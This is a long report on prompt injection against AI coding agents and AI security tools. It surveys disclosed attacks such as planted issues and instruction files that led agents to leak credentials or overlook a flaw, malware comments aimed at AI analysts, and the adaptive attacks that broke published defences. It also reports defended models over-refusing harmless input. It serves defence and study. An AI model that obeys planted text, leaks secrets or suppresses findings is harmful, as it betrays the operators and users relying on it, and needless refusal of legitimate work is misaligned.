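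In December 2025, Daelman reported in *PromptPwnd* that Google's project for Gemini CLI had this weakness. Its workflow copied each issue into the prompt of a model that could edit issues and had access to several keys. Daelman's company, Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, tested the weakness with a planted issue in a private copy of the project. The model put the copy's test keys into the text of the issue, which anyone could have read if the project had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

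SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes related attacks that the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed in April 2026. One targeted Claude Code Security Review, an AI security tool that checks pull requests. Text in a pull request's title made the agent run commands, and the agent then published the credentials it found as a security finding. Guan also extracted a key from Google's Gemini CLI Action and got past the protections of GitHub's Copilot Agent, though a person first had to assign the planted issue to Copilot.

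The fixes were partial. Anthropic blocked one command and Google added warnings to the system prompt, but Guan says the agents still had more tools than they needed. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design. Anthropic now says in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. It advises projects to require approval before the workflow runs for outside contributors.

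In August 2026, the security company Novee presented more attacks, this time on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own GitHub projects. A planted issue led Claude Code to run the attacker's code and expose credentials. Anthropic issued several patches and assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). SC Media reports that a later flaw let data leave in coded form through requests to a Hugging Face project. Novee also found that an attacker could keep control of an agent through workflow files the agent could change. As with the stored-note problem, text written in one run can affect the next.

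These were demonstrations by researchers, but the attack known as Clinejection was a real incident. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites the attack, which began with a planted issue, then corrupted files that a separate publishing job reused. This made it possible to publish an unauthorised package. Cline's account of the incident dates the release to 17 February 2026.

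### How common the weakness is

Wang and colleagues searched 13,392 workflows that use AI and judged 496 cases exploitable after reviewing them by hand. They didn't attack the live projects. In 429 cases, an attacker could use an issue's title or description, so they often wouldn't have to submit code.

In 419 cases, an ordinary script acted on the model's answer after the model had finished. For example, the model might choose labels for an issue, and the script would apply them. The script in such a workflow has to check the answer against a list of permitted values, because removing the model's tools wouldn't fix the problem. Many of these cases would let an attacker change labels or comments but wouldn't necessarily expose secrets.

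Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 ready-made AI components that projects add to workflows explicitly restrict who can start them. Among 881 workflows in which outside text could reach a sensitive step, 362 had an effective check, usually in the component. Safer default settings from component developers would therefore probably protect more projects than advice to each project would.

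### Instruction files in a pull request

Outside text can also reach the model through a file that the agent trusts. Projects give coding agents standing instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. A workflow that reviews a pull request copies the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file the contributor added or changed. The agent then loads that file as if the project's owner had written it.

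*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this in real GitHub workflows on temporary projects, comparing text planted in pull request and issue descriptions with planted instruction files. The table shows how many kinds of attack succeeded.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Planted instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
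| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Most of the models ignored orders in a description, but seven of the nine followed them when they were in an instruction file. The software around the model had presented the attacker's text as instructions before the review began. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still ignored the orders, so the choice of model matters too. But each attack had only five runs, and failing in all five is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

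One of the attacks stole an access key that GitHub's standard component for copying a project saves on the machine. The agent could find the key and include it in its review. Simulated tests can miss this attack because they don't reproduce the saved key. AgentDojo's simulated environment predicted only 4 of the 14 attacks that succeeded in real workflows.

The other attack kept Claude from reporting a flaw in the proposed code. According to the instruction file, a separate team was responsible for a certain kind of security check, and Claude then failed to report an unsafe check that it had reported without the file. The agent did not misuse a tool or reveal a secret, so a permission check would not have stopped the attack.

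### What the fixes prevent and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several fixes against nine attacks that succeeded when no fix was in place. They also ran five ordinary review tasks to check whether the reviewer was still useful with the fixes.

| Change to the workflow | Ordinary tasks that still worked | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save GitHub's access key | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
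| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove .md files from the proposed version | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three changes above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Review only listed authors' changes | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four changes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Not saving the key is the easiest choice, because it takes one line and had no downside in these tests. It doesn't protect other keys available to the job, such as the one that model usage is billed to. Restricting tools stopped all the tested credential thefts but broke an ordinary task that needed to run commands.

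Two attacks still worked with the first three changes combined. One used the pull request's description to influence the verdict, and the other ran up the bill for the model. Limiting the service to listed authors stopped both, but an open-source project may want automatic review mainly for strangers' code. Requiring a person to approve each run has a similar drawback, and the risk returns if that person misses the planted text. Isbarov and colleagues also made the reviewer purely advisory, so it could no longer merge code by itself, but all nine attacks still worked, including those that made it overlook a flaw.

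## How often the attempts appear and succeed

Researchers wrote most of the planted text in the experiments so far. It is harder to measure how often malware authors write it, because someone first has to find the files. In a survey of such files that Cisco Talos published on 8 October 2026, Fetterman reports 84 samples in four malware families, which Talos collected from January 2025 to July 2026. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

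Talos hunts for such files with CAIRN, a toolkit it released in September. As Fetterman explains in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026), the toolkit searches existing records about a suspicious file without downloading or running it. These records include text strings, antivirus labels and the file's behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspicious programs). CAIRN has up to 24 filters for different traces of AI, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. Further rules then check whether the traces suggest real use and whether they match a known malware family.

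VirusTotal's daily intake adds up to over 1.1 billion samples in those 19 months. If Talos had searched them all, 84 samples would be about one in 14 million. The share among malware would be higher because many uploads are harmless, but explicit messages to AI analysts still appear to be rare.

### FRUITSHELL and its copied comment

The first family in the survey, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script for PowerShell, a command language built into Windows. It opens a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives. Variables named after fruit disguise the connection. Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers were using the script, and Assured (2025) describes it as publicly available.

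A two-line comment at the top of the script tells AI models that they needn't analyse the file, then gives the cover story that the script only generates prime numbers. The cover story is weak because a model can see from the file alone that the script contains no code for generating primes.

Over the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of these scripts is a variant of FRUITSHELL. The scripts vary widely in complexity, and an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL also contains the comment.

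The copying shows that the idea spread, but not that it worked. The comment adds only two lines to the script and doesn't affect how it runs. An attacker could test the comment on a public scanner, but the identical wording suggests that few copiers tried to improve it. The shared wording also made the copies easy to find, whereas an attacker who rewrote the comment would have been harder to connect with FRUITSHELL.

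### The other families

The other three families are PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The surveyed techniques range from plain comments to "template spraying", which Cadieux (2026) describes in *Making sure the checks get printed* as an advanced way to trick specific models. The name suggests that the attacker fills a file with imitation chat markers for several models, hoping one set will match. Such markers made planted commands much more effective in the *ChatInject* experiments.

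MANTLEMAZE also disables EDR agents, the software that would monitor what it does if an AI security tool wrongly clears the file. It does this by abusing vulnerable drivers. Drivers let the operating system control hardware, and they run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the system, so a flawed one can let malware act there too.

### What the 35% means

The figure of about 35% applies only to the best techniques, so the average over all techniques should be lower. Cadieux leaves out this qualification and gives it as the rate for the techniques in general. The figure also comes from Talos's own tests, so it doesn't mean that 35% of the 84 samples got past a security tool in a real attack.

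The same rate can describe very different weaknesses. Suppose a technique works in 35% of runs on every model, and each run is independent. An attacker who submits three files then has a good chance of getting at least one through:

$$1-0.65^3\approx 73\%.$$

But if the technique always works on 35% of models and never works on the rest, sending more files to the same tool doesn't help the attacker, and the operator can remove the weakness by switching to a model on which the technique fails.

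The figure also needs a baseline, as in Canale's log tests. If a model classified 25% of the original files as benign and 35% of the same files with planted text, the text added only 10 percentage points.

The laboratory rates and the Talos figure were measured differently. Talos tested techniques it had found in malware, whereas the laboratory researchers mostly wrote their own text. The models and prompts also differed between studies. An outcome "in the attacker's favour" could include a refusal or a less severe label, which only some studies count as successes.

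Laboratory rates vary widely. In the malware study by Choi and colleagues, the rate of benign verdicts fell from 85.7% to 0% when only the model changed, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. Pandey and Bhujang's undefended log labelling had a rate of 68% with forged authority and 0% with an override, a difference only in the text. The Talos figure falls between these extremes, but this doesn't show whether malware authors write more or less effective text than researchers. It is also weak evidence about the crudest attempts, such as Skynet's override, which failed against both models in Check Point Research's informal test.

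### A larger collection with few evasion attempts

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples with any connection to AI. Some used a language model to carry out an attack, while others merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 of these (3%) appeared on customer computers that Palo Alto Networks protects. A separate search of files that the company's firewalls and endpoint software had sent for analysis found about 15 to 20 samples.

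Most of the other samples were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. Some of the research code was recognisable from details such as ransomware that demanded payment to an address from which nobody could recover the money, or programs set up to attack only the computer they ran on. Companies also upload known malware to check their defences, sometimes several times in a short period.

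The 12 samples on customers' computers belonged to five families. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably wrote part of the code with a language model. Another was a fake recipe application. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the five families as containing text for AI analysts, so the 3% isn't the share of evasion attempts that reach real targets. Unit 42 also concludes that AI doesn't help this malware evade detection, but this conclusion is mainly about how attackers write the code.

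The 3% figure is uncertain even as an estimate for AI-related malware in general. The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 samples first appeared later. It also searched for exact copies of each file, so it would have missed a version with one changed character. A count of distinct files is also a poor measure of exposure, since the recipe application alone reached more than 50 organisations.

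Palo Alto Networks says its own products blocked every sample on its way to a customer. The products raised alerts for all 12 samples on customers' computers. Even if these were 12 independent tests, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of roughly a quarter, but seven of the samples came from one family. The researchers also started from files already identified, so they couldn't find malware that nobody had recognised.

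Sophos counted incidents instead of files. Its managed security service tagged 86 cases for AI involvement in the year to 29 June 2026, and individual review confirmed 34 as adversarial AI activity, a category much broader than planted text. Since review ruled out more than half the cases, unreviewed counts of "AI attacks" can greatly overstate even this broad category.

### Planted instructions on the web

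The fake licence key for coding agents came from one of two web campaigns that Zscaler reported in July 2026. Both were real attempts to influence AI models, though neither targeted security tools. The attackers manipulated search rankings to make AI agents more likely to find their pages. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

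Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 models. Four models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the fraudulent payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the DeBank imitation as legitimate when they had no trusted reference, but none of the models did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

The 15% failure rate in the payment test is a share of models, so it isn't comparable with Talos's 35%, which is a share of test runs. An agent that makes a payment also has a different job from a tool that judges a file. The DeBank test is more relevant to phishing detection because the model had to judge whether a site was genuine. Its result supports giving the model a verified reference, as InjectDefuser does with its list of brands' genuine domains.

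There is less evidence of web pages aimed at security tools. Koide and colleagues found no clear examples among phishing sites, and the page Unit 42 found was aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements.

### What the searches miss

A cover story doesn't have to mention AI or address a model, so a filter for messages to AI analysts will usually miss it. A search like Talos's is therefore better at finding obvious commands than at finding cover stories, the kind of text that worked best in the malware study.

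Planted text must be plain text, and is therefore detectable, when a pipeline extracts readable strings and passes them to a model. Fetterman argues that this is always the case, but an agent can decode what it finds, so text aimed at an agent can be encoded. A search of extracted strings could also miss text that only a decompiler shows, as in some of Crawford and McClure's attacks. Even when the text is visible, a filter can't reliably distinguish a false product description from a true one. For the same reasons, Talos's advice to treat instructions addressed to AI analysts as a warning sign won't catch every attack.

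Successful evasions are especially hard to count. Suppose 200 malicious files contain planted text that fools the AI security tool in 70 cases. The tool catches the other 130, and later checks catch half of the 70. A collection of known malware would then contain the 165 files that were caught but not the 35 that escaped every check. Only 35 of the 165 had fooled the tool, so the apparent success rate would be 21% instead of 35%.

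CAIRN can avoid part of this problem because it can find a suspicious message in a file that antivirus engines do not flag. But someone still has to recognise that the file is malicious before it can count as malware, and a file with a convincing cover story is less likely to attract attention.

Other errors make the problem look larger than it is. Public collections can include researchers' demonstrations and repeated security tests alongside real attacks. Skynet, for example, looked like an experiment. FRUITSHELL was publicly available, and attackers also used it, so a copy could come from a criminal or a tester.

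Counts from different companies can't simply be added, because the companies may give the same malware different names. None of Talos's four families is named Skynet or macOS.Gaslight, although both appeared during the collection period. The nuclear-weapon comment in ESET's *GuardBreaker* became known in August 2026, after the period ended.

Cadieux calls the technique a growing trend. The spread of FRUITSHELL's comment supports this, but a total of 84 samples over 19 months doesn't show how fast the number is rising. Measuring that would require monthly counts from a search with the same filters and sources throughout. Otherwise, an increase could just mean that Talos had become better at finding the text.

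### Low prevalence and low risk

The number of attempts is only one part of the risk. A simple estimate of the expected damage over a given period is

$$D=n\,p\,s\,h,$$

where $n$ is the number of malicious files with planted text that reach an organisation, $p$ is the chance that the text fools its AI security tool, $s$ is the chance that a file which fooled the tool also gets past the other checks, and $h$ is the average harm from each file that gets through.

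The public counts give only a rough idea of $n$, and tests such as Talos's give some evidence about $p$. If $p$ were 35% and other checks missed 10% of the files that fooled the tool ($s$), 3.5% of all the files would get through. But $s$ may be higher for malware built to defeat several defences at once. MANTLEMAZE, for example, can disable the EDR agent that an organisation might rely on after a wrong verdict.

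The number of attempts can also rise quickly because planted text is easy to copy. The emails with invisible characters that Microsoft tracked increased roughly sixtyfold in a day. They weren't prompt injections, but they show how fast attackers can spread a text trick once they have a large distribution system. The harm from one success varies widely. A script on an isolated test computer may do nothing, while an infected software package can expose thousands of developers' passwords.

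An organisation can estimate $p$ and $s$ for its own system without waiting for better public counts. Working in an isolated environment, it can plant different kinds of text in known malware and compare the results with those for the original files. It can then count how many of the altered files get past the AI security tool, and how many of those also get past the other checks.

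## Filters and training that separate instructions from data

An organisation whose AI security tool is too easy to fool can try to make the model treat the attacker's text only as evidence, or it can screen the text before the model reads it. Most of these methods date from before 2025, and nearly all did well against the attacks their designers tried. Researchers later tested how the defences affect innocent input and whether they still work when an attacker adapts to them.

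### Marking the untrusted text

Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting in 2024. The tool changes the untrusted text so that it looks different from the operator's own words, and the system prompt describes the change and tells the model not to follow any instructions in text that has it. The original method has three versions:

```
original:     Meeting moved to Friday
delimited:    <<k7Q2 Meeting moved to Friday k7Q2>>
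datamarked:   Meeting^moved^to^Friday
encoded:      TWVldGluZyBtb3ZlZCB0byBGcmlkYXk=
```

Delimiters mark only the start and end of the untrusted text, so an attacker can forge a boundary inside it. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so the text after a forged ending is still marked. Encoding changes the text most, but the model must then decode it correctly, and weaker models often fail to.

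InjectDefuser and the marked fields in the log study both use delimiters. The other two versions are awkward for a security tool because they alter the evidence. A domain name with a marker in it no longer matches its entry in a list of known phishing domains, so the tool has to keep the original text for all other checks and the final report.

Spotlighting needs only a change to the prompt, so an operator can use it with any commercial model, but the model was never specifically trained to respect these markers.

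### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, also in 2024, to build the ranking into the model. The developer writes training conversations with instructions from the operator, the user, and text returned by tools. If a lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the operator's task, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish, the training rewards the model for following it. If it conflicts with the task, the target answer is the one the model would have given without that instruction.

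The right behaviour is simpler for an AI security tool than for a chatbot, because the tool should never follow instructions in a file it is examining. But the model still has to identify where each sentence came from, and experiments by Ye and colleagues showed how much it relies on style to do this.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), argue that every such separation gives the attacker something new to forge. An attacker can copy the delimiters or claim a high rank in the hierarchy. Like the NCSC's argument, this is a reason not to expect a guarantee, but it isn't evidence of how often forgery works, and training has made a large difference to that rate.

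### Separate channels

StruQ, also from 2024, combines markers and training:

1. The developer reserves special tokens for an instruction field and a data field.
2. An ordinary program puts the operator's task in the instruction field and the outside text in the data field. It deletes any reserved tokens from the outside text, so the attacker can't type a real field boundary.
3. The developer trains the model on examples in which the data field sometimes contains an extra instruction. The correct answer performs only the operator's task.

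SecAlign uses the same two fields but also shows the model what it should not do. Each training input $x$ contains a planted instruction and comes with two answers. The good answer $y_g$ performs the operator's task, and the bad answer $y_b$ obeys the planted instruction. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_g\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_g\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_b\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

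where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model may depart from its starting point. The value falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. A 2025 version, Meta SecAlign, applied the method to larger models.

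Both methods change the model's weights, so an organisation that rents a commercial model has to rely on the provider to do this training. They also teach the model only which text to obey, so false rules like those Liu and colleagues planted can still mislead it.

### Screening with an injection detector

An injection detector works outside the main model, so an operator can add one to any commercial model. It is usually a classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The operator can block flagged text or send it for another check.

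Planted text is rare, however, and this limits how useful an alarm can be. Suppose a tool receives a million files, of which 100 contain planted text. The detector finds 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other files. It then produces 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%.$$

If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, finding the 95 files takes about 840 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to raise false alarms on at most about one in 10,500 harmless files.

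The operator can raise the threshold. If the detector then found only 50 of the 100 files but raised a false alarm on 0.01% of the rest, a third of its 150 alarms would be correct. The operator can also pass every alarm to a second detector. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But detectors trained on similar attacks tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

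The assumed rate of one in 10,000 is probably too high for a public scanner, since the Talos survey suggests that text openly addressed to AI is far rarer. In the example, an alarm still raises the chance of planted text almost a hundredfold, which is enough to justify a further automatic check but not to block a file or interrupt a person.

### Which cues the defences learned

A classifier or a trained model can score well by learning what attacks usually look like. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tested for this using only harmless input. They checked whether the defenses relied on three cues: a text's position in the prompt, words that are common in attacks, and unfamiliar topics. They applied StruQ and SecAlign training to two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, and also tested five separate detectors.

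To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and scored the answers separately. The table gives the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
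| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

The undefended models treated the two questions almost alike, but every defended model refused the second far more often. When a prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ answered the later ones less and less often.

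This is partly what the training was meant to produce. In the training examples, a planted instruction appears as a second task after the first, and the model should ignore a second question if it arrives in the data field. The refusal is a mistake only if the question comes from the operator. Still, the result suggests that the models learned to ignore whatever comes late in the prompt, which is a cruder rule than checking which field the text is in.

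The evidence on topics is weaker. Li and colleagues report that defended models lost accuracy on subjects that the defence training didn't cover, but they didn't compare this with subjects it did cover. For three of the four defended models, the published averages also match the average results of the two-question test, so the loss mostly reflects refused second questions. On the first questions, which give a fairer idea of the general damage, MMLU accuracy fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Llama 3 with StruQ also wrote shorter answers than the original model, so the training may have shortened some of its reasoning.

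### Attack words in harmless text

For the remaining cue, the researchers used 113 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks, such as "sudo" (which runs a command with administrator rights) and "override". They compared the detectors' false alarms on these prompts with those on nearly 4,000 ordinary safe prompts, then removed the suspicious words and tried again.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary safe prompts | On safe prompts with attack words | On the same prompts without those words |
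|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the paper, a single such word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from comparing Lakera Guard's results on two different collections of prompts. Removing the words from the same prompts lowered Lakera Guard's false alarms by only about 11 percentage points, so most of the difference must have another cause. Removing the words had the largest effect on Protect AI's detector, cutting its false alarms by 30 points.

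The effect on the trained models was smaller and inconsistent. Of the prompts with attack words, Llama 3 refused 7.1% without a defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. Mistral refused 2.7% without a defence and 15.0% with StruQ, but none with SecAlign.

These results matter more for security tools than for most other uses. Words such as "sudo" rarely appear in what an office assistant reads, but they are common in the malware and intrusion logs that a security tool processes. Harmless files contain such text too. An installation script changes system settings with administrator rights, an antivirus product contains fragments of the attacks it looks for, and a blog post that warns about prompt injection will probably quote one. The 1% false alarm rate in the worked example is therefore optimistic for this material. A million files would produce about 74,000 false alarms at Prompt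 Guard 2's rate on ordinary safe prompts, which is the lowest of the five.

The tests used chat prompts, so the rates for files and logs may be quite different. Position could also matter, because a security prompt normally ends with the evidence. A tool that puts twenty log entries into one prompt might get worse answers about the last few, though Li and colleagues tested exam questions rather than evidence.

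When a detector wrongly flags a malicious file that contains no planted text, the error does no harm if an analyst looks at the file. But if the detector blocks the file from reaching the main model, the dangerous file gets no verdict, just as when planted text provokes the model to refuse.

Li and colleagues suggest training on innocent examples that resemble attacks. Security teams have plenty of these in their old logs, malware collections and documentation. It is an open question whether such training would also make the defence easier to evade.

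### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Most of these defences first did well in tests against fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this is the wrong test, because a real attacker can learn about the defence and change the text until the attack works. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and the rest to stop prompt injection.

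The researchers used automated attackers that proposed a text, got feedback on how well it worked, and revised it over many rounds. They put no tight limit on computing power. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The table covers the automated attacks on defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
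|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate fields | 100% of cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on good and bad answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Screen the text with a detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens the text with a detector | 71% |
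| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless task, and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. The contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting alone.

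Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, whereas the original method marks the untrusted text, so their result may not apply exactly to a tool that marks its evidence. But it agrees with the log study, in which forged boundaries got past marked fields even without adaptation.

Many of the successful texts presented the harmful step as a routine requirement of company policy or as something the system had to do before it could fulfill the user's request. A detector can catch such sentences only by also flagging ordinary business writing. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

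These rates shouldn't be taken as forecasts of how often attacks on an AI security tool would succeed. They mostly describe whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, not how often a single text works. The automated attackers also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a malware author can't normally see. But a malware author can learn the verdict by submitting files to a public scanner, and the human contestants succeeded with limited feedback. In most of the injection tests, the goal was to make an agent take a harmful action or print a set phrase. None of them tested whether an attacker could get malware declared benign.

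At the other extreme, a detector that matches the comment in FRUITSHELL, one of the malware samples Talos collected, will stop every exact copy of that comment. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors as a limited part of a broader defence, because they need few resources to block unsophisticated attempts. An operator needs results from tests with fixed attacks, which measure protection against people who copy known attacks, and from adaptive tests, which measure protection against people who change an attack after it fails.

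### EchoLeak

In 2025, a flaw called EchoLeak showed that a filter could fail in this way in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a major commercial assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, explains that the flaw could leak data with no action by the user. The victim didn't have to click a link or even open the attacker's email.

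Microsoft already had a classifier to catch planted instructions. Aim Labs, the research team that discovered the Copilot flaw, got past it with an email that seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI model. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the email's instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

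Ordinary office email is full of instructions to the recipient, so a classifier that treated them all as attacks would be useless. An agent that sorts reported phishing emails has the same problem, since nearly every phishing email tells the recipient to do something.

### What followed the early defences

Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks also failed, and that only training that kept searching for new attacks gave real protection. Model developers have since moved in this direction. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, so that OpenAI can fix them before release. OpenAI said it did this because human testers can't keep pace and its latest models already score close to the maximum on the usual robustness tests.

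Published results have improved quickly. The table lists several from 2026, but only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
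| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent Red Teaming, one attempt | about 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Agent Red Teaming, one attempt | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

The first four figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's report of February 2026, show how much depends on the setting and on the number of attempts. They also show that repeated attempts aren't independent. If each one had a separate 17.8% chance, the attacker would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt:

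$$1-(1-0.178)^8\approx 79\%.$$

In the test, it took about 200, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. An attacker who fails several times on a hard one gains little by continuing.

Agent Red Teaming is a benchmark of 19 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, which ran it with the UK AI Security Institute. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, reports that the model's attack success rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Fable 5 is the same model with stricter safeguards. The coding figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 allow 200 attempts per scenario and come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the model's report. Opus 4.8 appears to resist attacks in coding less well than the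 older Opus 4.6, but stronger attacks could explain this.

According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, the kind that security tools face, therefore succeeded almost 300 times as often as direct ones.

Newer models have since replaced these. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* is dated 9 November 2026, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has safety reports from the same month on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and three Gemini 4 models. Gray Swan's contest that month gives a rough idea of how well such models resist attacks. Of 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan uses these contests to collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these aren't rates for injections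 alone.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI risk assessments, so it benefits from finding weaknesses that others miss. If the description is right, the failure of every attack on the other benchmarks shows only that the model resists the attacks they contain.

### Obedience is only part of the problem

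These tests measure whether an agent obeys planted instructions. *Prompt Injection Robustness* defines the attack as hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for the user's commands. PromptArmor gives models office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the attacker steals data, installs ransomware or manipulates a system. The report on Fable 5.2 covers prompt injection in its chapter on agentic safety (contents list in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

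A cover story gives no orders, so it falls outside that definition. A model could resist every attack in such a benchmark and still misclassify a keystroke recorder as part of a security product. Similarly, in the malware study by Choi and colleagues, overrides did not sway Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most cover stories did. A benchmark that checks only whether an agent stole data or damaged a system would also miss an attack that made the agent wrongly close an alert.

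The model that best resists injected instructions isn't necessarily the best choice for security work. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious requests more reliably. But in tests on cybersecurity coding tasks, it also refused more legitimate requests. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity safeguards, and the version with fewer restrictions, Mythos 5.2, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved.

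A security team choosing a model can use the published injection rates to rule out the weakest candidates. To compare the rest, it needs to test them on malicious files with false product descriptions, log entries with forged approvals, and harmless files full of attack vocabulary. It has to count wrong verdicts and refusals as well as injected instructions that the model obeyed.

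## Pipelines that limit what a deceived model can do

No prompt, filter or training method has reliably stopped planted text, so an operator should expect it to mislead the model sometimes. How much the attacker then gains depends on the rest of the pipeline. Researchers have measured how well some protective designs work in security tools, but others are so far only recommendations.

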